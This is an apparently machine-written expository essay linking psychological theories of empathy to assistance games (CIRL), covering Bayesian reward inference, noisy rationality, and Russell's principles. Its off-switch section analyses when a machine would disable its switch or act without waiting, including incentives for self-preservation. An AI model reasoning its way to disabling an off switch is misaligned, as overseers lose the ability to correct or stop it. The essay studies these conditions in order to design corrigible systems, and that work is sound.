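# Assistance games and the two halves of empathy: learning what a person wants, and wanting it for them

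## What empathy consists of, and how an assistance game works

An assistance game is a mathematical model of one party helping another. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what that reward depends on, so the machine has to work it out from what the person does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues gave the model its standard form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) and offered it as a definition of the value alignment problem, the problem of building machines whose actions serve the values of the people around them.

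An assistance game has two parts that resemble what people mean by empathy. The machine infers what a person wants, which is close to seeing things from that person's side. It also takes that person's reward as its own, which is close to caring how things turn out for them. If the resemblance holds, a designer could build in the caring, and the machine would only have to learn what the person wants. When applied to a machine, "empathy" and "concern" describe what it is designed to do and don't imply that it feels anything.

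### The components of empathy

Psychologists use the word "empathy" for several things and disagree about which of them it should refer to. In *These Things Called Empathy*, the social psychologist Daniel Batson counts more than half a dozen and treats each as a separate psychological state, not as part of a larger whole. Three of these states matter for assistance games.

Perspective-taking means working out what another person believes, wants or feels; many authors call it cognitive empathy. Affective sharing means feeling something like what the other person feels. According to *Heartfelt empathy*, seeing or thinking of someone in an emotional state automatically sets off the same state in the observer. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* distinguishes affective sharing, in which the observer still knows whose feeling it is, from the more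 primitive contagion that makes infants cry when they hear other babies cry. Empathic concern means being moved to promote the other person's welfare.

Definitions of empathy often leave out concern. The review of reviews in *To empathize with a group or an individual* found four recurring aspects: understanding, feeling, sharing in another person's world, and distinguishing oneself from that person. The list does not include caring what happens to the other person, so someone who calls a machine empathic may not mean that it cares about anyone.

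The standard questionnaire in the field, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, keeps the strands apart. Davis (1980), in *A Multidimensional Approach to Individual Differences in Empathy*, complained that earlier tests added answers about understanding and answers about emotion into one score, which hid what each contributed to behaviour. He started with more than fifty statements, collected answers from 452 people, and ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups the statements people tend to answer alike. Four groups came out. A second version with 427 students gave the same four, and Davis kept seven statements for each, making 28 in all. Respondents rate each statement from 0 ("does not describe me well") to 4 ("describes me very well"). The four scales are:

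- Perspective-taking, the tendency to adopt other people's point of view. One statement has the respondent imagining, before criticising somebody, how it would feel to be in their place.
- Empathic concern, feelings of warmth and compassion for people in trouble: "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me."
- Personal distress, the respondent's own anxiety when things go badly for others: "Being in a tense emotional situation scares me."
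- Fantasy, the tendency to enter into fiction: "I really get involved with the feelings of the characters in a novel."

More than 1,100 further students completed the final version, and the results supported the four scales for both men and women. Perspective-taking and empathic concern were only modestly correlated (.33 for men and .30 for women), so each score accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. *Self-oriented affective empathy is associated with increased negative affect* later reported a similar correlation of .32 in a sample of 259. The *Interpersonal Reactivity Index* page of Eckerd College, where Davis went on to teach, accordingly describes empathy as a set of separate but related constructs.

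The index has two limits that matter for applying its terms to machines. First, it records how people describe their own habits and doesn't test whether they read others correctly, so a respondent can score high on perspective-taking and still guess wrong about everyone. Second, none of its four scales isolates affective sharing. Personal distress comes nearest, but it measures a bystander's discomfort about their own situation, which need not match anything the other person feels.

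The usual definition of concern is Batson's. His *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009) describes it as an emotion directed at someone in need, "elicited by and congruent with the perceived welfare" of that person. It includes sympathy, compassion and tenderness. In Batson's account, people feel it when they see that someone is in need and value that person's welfare for its own sake. It then produces altruistic motivation, which he defines as a state whose ultimate goal is to increase the other person's welfare. Someone who helps in order to feel better or look good has a different ultimate goal, even if the help is the same.

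Batson denies that concern comes from seeing oneself in the other, and he and his colleagues tested this in an experiment. Undergraduate women read a newspaper article about a volunteer helping "Kayla" to recover from a badly broken leg. Depending on the version, Kayla was a twenty-year-old student, a small child, an adult dog or a puppy. The readers rated the student as most like themselves, yet they reported the least concern for her: 4.25 on a seven-point scale, against 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. This is evidence against similarity as the source of concern. Batson instead explains concern for strangers as an extension of the care parents feel for their young. The experiment supports this less clearly, since the readers reported more concern for the adult dog than for the puppy.

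Researchers dispute whether concern requires affective sharing. The primatologist Frans de Waal, replying to Batson, argued that another's plight moves us because it partly becomes our own. Batson answered that concern can occur without sharing, since onlookers feel for an unconscious accident victim who feels nothing they could share. He also warned that perspective-taking can occur without concern, as when a chess player or a negotiator uses it to defeat an opponent.

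### From rewards to a shared game

A reward function assigns a number to what happens, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function, and a program learns behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is at least roughly optimal for it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) named two uses for IRL: acquiring skills from an expert, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

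IRL by itself yields a description of what a person is after and leaves open what the machine should do with it. A machine that learns of someone's wish for coffee ought to fetch coffee, not develop a taste for it. IRL also treats the person as someone performing alone, unaware of any pupil. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dealt with both difficulties by putting the person and the machine into one game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. They define it by a list of ingredients:

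M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the acts open to the human H and the robot R.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ from state s, given what both players do.
- Θ is the set of possible values of θ, the reward parameter, which stands for whatever the person values.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward, a single function for both players.
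- P₀(s₀, θ) is the probability distribution from which the starting state and θ come. Both players know it.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a value of θ. Only the person sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and see what the other did. The state then changes according to T. An optimal pair of strategies maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards.

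Later papers vary the details. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) has the person act first at each step, so that the machine can respond to what it has just seen. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies many short rounds in which the person observes a preference and acts, the assistant sees only the act and responds, and both receive the reward. The preference may change from one round to the next. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces assistance games to two sources, the CIRL paper and earlier work by Fern and colleagues on "hidden-goal" problems. Fern's group treated the person as part of the environment, whereas CIRL makes the person a player with a reason to teach the machine.

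Both players in CIRL "receive" the reward in the sense that it determines how good their strategies are, but the machine does not observe it. The machine's strategy takes only states and actions as input, so it cannot work back from its score to θ. To do well, it has to rely on what it can infer from those states and actions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let their assistant see the size of the reward after each round, but never the preference behind it.

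### Belief and choice

The machine's knowledge of the person takes the form of a belief, a probability distribution b over the values in Θ. The belief starts from P₀ and changes every time the person acts. To change it the machine needs a human model, an assumption about how a person with given wants would behave, written π(a | s, θ): the probability that someone with parameter θ does a in state s. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief:

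b′(θ) = b(θ) · π(a | s, θ) / Σ b(θ̃) · π(a | s, θ̃)

The sum in the denominator runs over every candidate value θ̃ and only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the numerator determines their relative sizes. Values of θ under which the observed act was likely gain probability, and the others lose it. If the human model gives the act the same probability whatever the person wants, the belief does not change.

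When its turn comes, the machine picks the act with the highest expected reward under the new belief:

aᴿ = the act that maximises Σ b′(θ) · Q(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

Here Q is the reward from the current step plus the reward expected from good play afterwards, if θ is the true value. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use this rule, which simplifies the problem by assuming that all doubt about θ is gone after the current step. They prove that this assumption doesn't reduce the reward in a certain class of games. In general it does, because a machine that expects to remain uncertain may do better to ask a question or wait than to take the act that looks best at the moment.

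Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that every CIRL game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which part of the state stays hidden. Finding the best strategy in the general case means solving that problem. A corollary is that there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the machine looks only at the current state and its belief b. Large games still can't be solved exactly, but approximate methods have improved a great deal. Earlier experiments had about ten possible goals or fewer, while Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for building houses in the video game Minecraft, where there are around 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

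In the psychologists' terms, the belief b corresponds to perspective-taking and the payoff R to empathic concern. The correspondence is strongest for the belief. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) treats theory of mind, the everyday ability to tell what others believe and want from what they do, as an inference problem and describes it with much the same formal tools as IRL. Experiments with people have confirmed several predictions of that account, so the update rule is a plausible, if idealised, model of how one person works out what another wants.

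The machine's payoff matches concern less closely. In both, the other person's good is the ultimate goal, which Batson thought essential. But Batson's concern arises when someone sees a person in need, and it varies with how much they value that person. The payoff is in place before the machine encounters anyone, and it covers mild preferences, such as one for staples, as well as serious problems, such as a broken leg.

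Affective sharing has no counterpart in an assistance game, because nothing in the list of ingredients describes a state of the machine that comes to resemble a state of the person. The reward is common because the designer wrote one function for both players, not because one player's pleasure sets off the other's. De Waal would consider the lack of affective sharing a fundamental gap, though Batson need not.

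### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the rules with a person and a robot making office supplies. The parameter θ lies between 0 and 1. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ, so a person with a low θ prefers staples. The person goes first and makes two staples, one of each item, or two paperclips. The robot watches and then ends the game by making 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

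At the start, the machine considers every value of θ equally likely. It assumes the person follows a simple policy, making two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. Suppose the person makes two staples. Under that policy, this act has probability 1 for every θ below 1/3 and 0 for the rest. Multiplying these probabilities by the starting belief leaves a belief spread evenly from 0 to 1/3, with a mean of 1/6.

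The reward depends on θ in a straight line, so the expected reward of each option equals its reward at the mean. Ninety staples are worth 90 × 5/6 = 75. Fifty of each come to 50, whatever θ is, and ninety paperclips to 90 × 1/6 = 15. The machine makes staples. The same arithmetic covers the other cases:

| The person makes | Belief about θ | Mean | 90 staples | 50 of each | 90 paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
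| nothing yet | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| two staples | 0 to 1/3 | 1/6 | 75 | 50 | 15 |
| one of each | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/2 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| two paperclips | 2/3 to 1 | 5/6 | 15 | 50 | 75 |

Without watching the person, the machine would make 50 of each item and earn the person 50. After watching the person make two items, it earns 66.7 on average, and a machine that knew θ exactly would earn 67.8. The small difference comes from people just inside the middle band. Someone with θ = 0.4 makes one of each, so the machine makes 50 of each, and the person gets 50 when 90 staples would have brought 54. The machine falls short here only because it doesn't know θ exactly. Its assumptions are all true, and watching the person again could narrow its belief further.

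The simple policy makes the arithmetic easy, but a person who cared only about the two items in hand would not follow it. At θ = 0.4, two staples are worth 1.2 and one of each is worth only 1. A person who always takes the larger immediate reward makes one of each only when θ is exactly 1/2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this behaviour demonstration by an expert, and classical IRL assumes it. A machine that correctly models such a person infers from two staples that θ lies between 0 and 1/2, with a mean of 1/4, and so values 90 staples at 67.5.

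A person who knows that the machine is watching can do better still. If the person makes two staples and the machine follows with ninety, the total is 92(1 − θ). If the person makes one of each and the machine follows with fifty of each, the total is 1 + 50 = 51. The two totals are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. At θ = 0.49, this lowers the value of the person's own items by 0.02 but raises the value of the machine's from 45.9 to 50. The person has an incentive to teach without being told to, because the two share a payoff and anything the machine learns about θ increases the person's reward.

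Two staples therefore support a different belief under each of these policies, and a machine that assumed the wrong one would misread them.

### The noisily rational person

Real people do not follow sharp rules, and a human model that gives some acts a probability of zero is brittle: one slip by the person rules out the true θ for good. Most work in the field therefore assumes a noisily rational person, who picks better acts more often without always picking the best:

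π(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, ã; θ))

The sum is over all acts ã available to the person, and Q is the total reward the person can expect after an act. The rationality parameter β measures how close to optimal the person's choices are. When β = 0, every act is equally likely. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best act, or is split evenly among the best acts if several tie. The formula is also called Boltzmann rationality or softmax choice.

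A person with θ = 0.1 who thinks only about the two items being made values two staples at 1.8, one of each at 1, and two paperclips at 0.2. With β = 1, the person makes two staples 61% of the time, one of each 27%, and two paperclips 12%. With β = 5, the person makes two staples 98% of the time.

The machine's inference weakens accordingly. If it correctly takes the person to choose with β = 1 and sees two staples, it can't rule out any value of θ, and the mean of its belief moves only from 0.5 to about 0.35. Making 90 staples is then worth 58 in expectation, still more than the 50 from making 50 of each. At β = 0 the two staples would carry no information, and the machine would make 50 of each.

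However, more rationality does not always mean more information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated navigation task, in which a person first steers a robot across a grid and the robot then acts alone. They varied the β that the robot assumed and found that it lost the least reward from not knowing θ when β was intermediate. A robot that assumes a very low β learns nothing from the person's path. One that assumes a very high β expects the person to take the single best path, so it cannot distinguish between the many values of θ that share that path.

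Besides being convenient, the exponential form can be derived from conditions on choice, as Pitis (2026) shows in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. The central condition is that the odds of choosing one act over another depend only on the difference in their value, not on what other acts are available. With three acts a, b and c, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c. So adding differences in value multiplies the odds, and if better acts are always more likely, only an exponential function does that. However, Pitis means these conditions as advice for designing agents, and the derivation is not evidence that people choose this way.

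The central condition fails when options resemble one another. At θ = 1/2, all three of the person's options in the office-supply game are worth 1, so the formula gives each a probability of one third. If the designer lists "two staples" twice, once for each hand, the formula gives making two staples a total probability of one half, although the person hasn't changed. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid the problem by merging acts that have equivalent effects before they apply the formula.

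The model is also used well beyond assistance games. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it to unify many kinds of human feedback, treating each as an approximately rational choice from a set of options. It also underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train chatbots on people's comparisons between answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard practice in this method treats β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback, so careful and careless judgements count equally as evidence. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the formula describes a failure to optimise but does not itself model learning. Describing someone who chooses badly because they don't yet know what they like requires a different model, or at least an added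 assumption about how their estimates improve.

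## The case that caring is fixed and only understanding is learned

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the assistance game so that the machine's belief changes with the evidence while its payoff stays the same, a choice they explained with a remark about coffee. In a simpler design, a machine would watch people, infer their reward function by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and adopt that function as its own. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher's retrospective, describes a large-scale version of this plan, which was to apply IRL to a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and train an AI to maximise the inferred reward.

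Hadfield-Menell and colleagues objected that a robot that learned in this way that people want coffee in the morning would end up wanting coffee itself. They thought the flaw was easy to fix. The robot should always have "the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human", and should get better at pursuing that objective as it learns what the reward is.

If a robot copies a person's reward for "I have coffee", it is rewarded for having coffee itself, because "I" now refers to the robot. In an assistance game, the reward is a function of the state of the world, so it can rise when the person has coffee and stay the same when the robot does.

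The claim can be put exactly. With belief b, the machine looks for the strategy that maximises

Σ b(θ) · E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | θ]

where rₜ is the value of R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) at step t. Evidence about the person enters through b and nowhere else. The function R and the aim of maximising it are the same on the last day as on the first. In the office-supply game, the machine makes 50 of each item before it has seen anything and 90 staples after it has seen the person make two. Throughout, it counts 90 staples as worth 81 to a person with θ = 0.1. It has only become more confident that it is dealing with someone like that.

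A sceptic could reply that expected reward drives the machine, and expected reward did change. The reply is fair when nothing more can be learned. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) acknowledges that such a machine behaves exactly as if the average of the rewards it considers possible were the true one. This equivalence no longer holds when evidence is still to come. A machine that treats its current average as the truth has no reason to seek that evidence, whereas one that aims at the person's actual reward may gain by asking, waiting or accepting correction. Much of the case for assistance games consists of showing that it does gain.

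### Russell's three principles

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the CIRL and off-switch papers and of the standard AI textbook, built a general programme on this design. 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, an interview with him, lists the three principles from his book *Human Compatible*:

1. The machine has one objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
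2. At the start it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its information about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) calls the first a principle of altruism and the second one of humility. By "altruism" he means only that the robot has no objective of its own and serves a person's "values", which are whatever that person would prefer their life to be like. This is close to Batson's definition, in which altruism depends on the ultimate goal, but Russell doesn't require any emotion to produce that goal.

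The principle excludes even an innate drive for self-preservation. One of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics requires robots to protect themselves, but Russell wrote in a 2016 article for Scientific American that his machine would have "no innate desire to protect itself". He told 80,000 Hours that a separate duty is unnecessary, because a machine that helps people by existing already has a reason to stay in working order. That reason lasts only as long as its existence benefits them.

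Serving someone's preferences also differs from imitating their conduct. In the talk, Russell imagines a passport official who takes bribes to feed a family and send the children to school. A robot that understands this motive doesn't have to steal, and can help with the schooling instead. Russell also cites Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to a computer. Lee played a move that lost the game, but he didn't want to lose. To interpret that move, a machine needs a model of human thinking that includes its limits.

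In *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016), Russell also calls a request evidence of what someone wants, and "not ground truth". A robot built on his principles would have asked Midas whether he meant his wish to include his food, drink and relatives. In conventional AI this question would not arise, because the system has only the stated objective to pursue.

After the talk, the TED host Chris Anderson asked what would stop a very intelligent robot from deciding that knowledge is better than ignorance and rewriting its own goals. Russell answered that the robot is supposed to learn, and that it would become more certain only as it became more correct. Its designers would build it to interpret evidence properly, for instance by allowing for the fact that old books are mostly about kings and princes. This answers a worry about the second principle, but Anderson had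 also asked about the first. A defender can add that a machine whose goal is to realise people's preferences has a reason to keep that goal, because it would expect to realise them less well if it adopted another. A defender who argues this is assuming that the machine has the right goal to begin with.

### Teaching and learning

If the payoff is fixed and shared, some helpful behaviour should follow without anyone programming it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first showed this for teaching, in games like the office-supply one, where the machine watches the person and then acts alone.

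Suppose the person gives the expert demonstration that classical IRL assumes, always taking the larger immediate reward. The machine's best strategy is then to infer θ by IRL and act on the mean of its belief. Now keep the machine's strategy as it is and ask what the person should do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in some games the answer is to stop behaving like an expert. In symbols, with πᴱ for the expert's policy and br for the best response to a policy,

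br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ.

The proof is the office-supply game, in which a person with θ = 0.49 does better by making one of each item than by making two staples.

To see how much teaching could matter in a larger problem, they used the navigation task in which they also varied the robot's assumed β. The reward at each square depended on how close it was to certain landmarks, and θ gave each landmark a weight between −1 and 1. The person steered for the first half of the time, and the robot then started again from a random square.

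The simulated person followed one of two policies. The expert maximised reward along the path. The instructive demonstrator chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) measures how much of each landmark's influence the path picks up, and φ_θ is the value of φ that the robot would expect on average from someone with that θ. The first term is the reward from the path. The second penalises paths that would mislead the robot, and η sets the size of the penalty.

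In one example, the grid had two areas of high reward. The expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where the maximum was. The instructive demonstrator visited both areas, and the robot's estimate of the reward was much closer to the truth.

The full experiment tested both policies on the same 500 randomly drawn values of θ in each condition, with either 3 or 10 landmarks. The researchers measured how much reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate of θ, how far the estimated rewards were from the true ones, and how much the behaviour implied by the estimate differed from that implied by the true θ. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures (p < .0001). On the last two, the advantage was larger with 3 landmarks than with 10, which the researchers took to mean that fewer landmarks made teaching easier.

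This is good evidence that teaching helps when the teacher and the learner share a reward. It is weaker evidence about people, because the simulated teacher knew its own θ exactly and knew how the robot would learn. The robot only watched. In a full solution to the game, the person chooses acts partly for what they convey, and the machine interprets them as chosen for that purpose. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac report that machines built this way respond more to people's cues, and are less prone to overconfidence, than machines that take each act at face value. According to them, the benefit doesn't depend on how accurately the machine models the person.

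### Asking and waiting

A machine with a fixed aim and incomplete knowledge of what a person wants may also have reason to ask questions. Shah, Freire and colleagues argue this in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), which compares assistance with what they call reward learning. In a reward-learning system, one part interacts with the person to estimate the reward, possibly with some uncertainty, and another part acts on that estimate. An assistant does both at once, so it can choose its current actions based partly on what it expects to learn later.

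Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, explained the difference on the podcast TalkRL using the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. Alice is at the office and can't be reached, and the robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies have the same crust, so an assistant can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her about the filling, and finish the pie. A reward-learning system can't form this plan, because the part that plans can't ask her questions.

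Suppose the right pie is worth 3 to Alice, a wrong one is worth nothing, and the robot considers the three fillings equally likely. If it guesses, its expected reward is 1. If it waits and asks, it gets 3 minus a penalty for the delay, so it should wait as long as the penalty is less than 2. If Alice liked all three fillings equally, her answer would be worth nothing and the robot would have no reason to bother her. The robot needs no separate reward for asking, because the answer's value comes entirely from the pie.

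An assistant can leave most questions unasked because the answers wouldn't affect what it is about to do. A robot whose task was to learn Alice's reward function might ask what time she likes dinner, what colour she would paint her house, and where she would hide if aliens arrived from Mars, since each answer would give it information about that function. An assistant can put off the question about aliens until their arrival seems likely.

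An assistant can also learn from someone in the middle of a task. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, the robot can work out what she is doing and fetch the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A reward-learning system could watch her bake one pie and help with the next.

These advantages depend on the machine's prospect of learning more while it acts, as well as on its uncertainty. A reward-learning system may also be uncertain, and may maximise expected reward over everything it considers possible, but it lacks that prospect. Shah and colleagues accordingly found that assistance becomes equivalent to reward learning when all communication has to take place before the machine acts. Shah acknowledges that the comparison describes machines that behave optimally and doesn't address how to build them. Developers could use human feedback to train either kind of system. Laidlaw and colleagues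 nevertheless argue that assistance games have the advantage of removing the incentives for deception that arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Shah's doctoral work, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, gives another case where acting directly on an inferred reward goes wrong. A robot enters a room and sees unbroken vases on a table. If it knows that vases break easily and can't be put back together, it can infer that somebody has taken care not to break them. Shah shows how to draw such conclusions from a single look at the room. But a reward inferred this way will strongly favour the room as it is, since the inference assumes that people have already arranged it to suit themselves. A robot that maximised that reward would have little reason to change anything, even to cook dinner. Shah therefore has the robot maximise a reward that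 only the person knows, using the state of the room as initial evidence and combining it with what the person does next.

### The off switch

The best-known result in favour of the design concerns whether a machine will let people turn it off. As Russell likes to say, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, so a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has an incentive to disable its off switch, even if it has no survival instinct.

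The off-switch game reduces the problem to one decision. The machine is considering an act that would be worth U to the person. It doesn't know U, and the person does. The machine can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce the act and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. Being off is worth 0. The payoffs, which both players share, are:

| The machine's move | Person would press the switch | Person would allow the act |
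|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Announce and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the machine assigns probability 0.6 to the act being worth +10 and 0.4 to it being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off gives 0. If the machine waits, a rational person who knows U will allow the act when it is worth +10 and press the switch when it is worth −20. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the machine does best by leaving the decision to the person.

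The same reasoning works for any belief about U. If the person is rational and informed, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), because the person blocks every harmful act and allows every beneficial one. Without the person, the machine must make one choice for all cases, so the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). The first value is never smaller than the second, and it is strictly larger whenever the machine assigns some probability to both harm and benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this as their first theorem and compared it to the standard result in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value.

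The theorem requires the person's choice to depend on U. If the machine treated the switch as triggered at random, waiting would be worth some fraction of E[U] and could never be worth more than the better of acting and switching off. An earlier attempt by Soares and colleagues, which adjusted the machine's utility function directly, could at best make it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. In the off-switch game, the machine has an incentive to keep the switch because a press is evidence about the reward it is trying to maximise.

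People make mistakes, however, and the incentive shrinks as they do. Let the person choose wrongly with probability e, whatever the value of U. In the example, waiting is now worth 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e. This is still better than switching off as long as e is below 3/7, or about 43%. The margin narrows quickly as the machine grows more confident that the act is good:

| Probability that the act is worth +10 | Acting at once | Waiting for a faultless person | Waiting is best if the person errs less than |
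|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | never strictly best |

A machine that is certain what a person wants gains nothing by waiting for that person's decision, even if the person never makes mistakes. If the person does make mistakes, waiting leads to worse results. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a machine is sometimes right not to wait. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has fairly reliable information about what it should do, and they say it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. When Anderson asked whether designers could hardwire a machine to comply with every attempt to switch it off, Russell called that a terrible idea.

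Real mistakes are less likely when more is at stake, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyzed a noisily rational person, who allows the act with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). With β = 0.1, the person in the example allows the good act 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, and waiting is worth about 3.4. With β = 0.01, those figures are 52% and 45%, and the value of waiting falls slightly below zero, so the machine switches itself off.

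For a machine whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derived an exact expression for the advantage of waiting over the best alternative:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

The function π(U) is the probability that the person allows an act worth U, and π′ is the rate at which that probability rises with U. C is the event that the person overrules what the machine would have done on its own. The first term is the machine's uncertainty multiplied by how well the person's choices track the value of the act. The second term is the machine's expected loss if the person overruled it at random. If better acts were on average no more likely to be allowed, the first term would be zero or less, and the machine would gain nothing by waiting.

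An overconfident machine is hard to correct, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered the value it produced, and the loss was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from.

The game also makes the person's decision the only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the machine had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources as a condition for deference, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and a person whose interventions are rational enough to be informative. It also cites Milli and colleagues' finding that a machine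 with a good model of an imperfectly rational person can serve that person better than one that follows orders literally. On this view, deference is valuable when it improves the outcome for the person, and a machine with a wrong model of the person can misjudge when it does.

### What the argument takes for granted

In all of these results, the machine maximises the reward of the person it is helping. This holds only if three parts of the design are right, and the designer supplies all three.

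The true θ has to be one of the values in Θ, because Bayes' rule never gives any probability to a value that starts with none. The designer of an office-supply robot might assume that nobody prefers staples, and let θ range only from 1/2 to 1. Even if a person with θ = 0.1 made nothing but staples, a robot that treated the person as noisily rational would concentrate its belief near 1/2 and settle on making 50 of each item. That is worth 50 to this person, while 90 staples would have been worth 81.

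The reward formula also has to be right. In the office-supply game, every additional item is worth something, whatever the value of θ. Someone with room for only twenty items would be better off if the robot made fewer, but no value of θ describes such a person. By watching them, the robot would become more certain about θ without learning that their storage space is limited.

Finally, the robot's model of the human has to be right, because it determines what the robot infers from each act. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) tested this with simulated people who were still finding out which of several options they liked. A robot with the correct model of how they learned improved results for all four kinds of imperfect learner in the study. A robot that assumed they already knew what they liked, and chose with some noise, could leave them worse off than if they had no assistance, even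 though it was also trying to maximise their reward.

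## The case that caring takes its content from the model of the person

The main objection to the design is that the machine never observes the person's reward, so it can only maximise an estimate that depends on its model of the person. If that estimate is wrong, the machine can keep the aim "give her whatever she wants" and still pursue something she doesn't want.

### A payoff the machine can't see

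In the office-supply game, what the machine should believe after the person chose two staples depended on which policy it assumed she was following. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac make the general point that the machine's new belief depends on the person's entire policy, not just on the act she chose.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) distinguishes a person's values, V, from the AI's representation of them, V′, and gives the AI the goal of maximising V′. An assistance game is defined using V, but its machine also has only V′ to act on.

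In the ideal solution of the game, an incorrect model of the person can't lead the machine to pursue something she doesn't want. The person and the machine settle on a pair of strategies before she learns θ, so the machine knows exactly how she will behave for each value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players this way is "clearly infeasible in reality", though they think it might help in training people to be better teachers. With real people, the designer has to guess the person's strategy.

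The assistant studied by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues is an exception because it sees the size of the reward after each round. It can learn by trial and error which response to each of the person's acts brings the most reward, without any model of her. If she also follows the learning procedure the researchers designed for her, the two can approach about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The researchers prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, under a standard assumption about which problems are hard to compute.

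A direct signal of a person's reward would let an assistant discover that it had misread them, but nobody can measure another person's reward. A designer would have to use ratings, smiles or repeat purchases instead, and somebody has to interpret those too. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) make the same point about training on human feedback, that the designer must assume a model of how people form preferences because the reward is unobservable. They then studied whether people can be influenced to express their preferences in the way the model assumes, which would fix the mismatch without changing the model.

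### Two ways to care about what she wants

Philosophers distinguish two readings of a sentence about what somebody wants. In an example from *de dicto and de se reference matters for alignment*, Zora says that Jamal wants to marry the prettiest girl in the county. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), Jamal wants to marry whoever fits that description, and would want to marry someone else if he changed his mind about who was prettiest. On the *de re* reading ("about the thing"), Jamal is in love with a particular woman, and it is Zora who considers her the prettiest.

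"The machine cares about what she wants" is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose she wants staples. A machine that cares *de dicto* aims at whatever she wants, and this leads it to make staples only if it believes that she wants them. A machine that cares *de re* aims at the things that are in fact good for her, which here means staples. If θ\* is the true value of her reward parameter, the first machine chooses the act a that maximises

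Σ b(θ) · R(a; θ)

and the second chooses the act that maximises

R(a; θ\*).

The two formulas recommend the same act when the belief b is concentrated on θ\*. Otherwise they may not.

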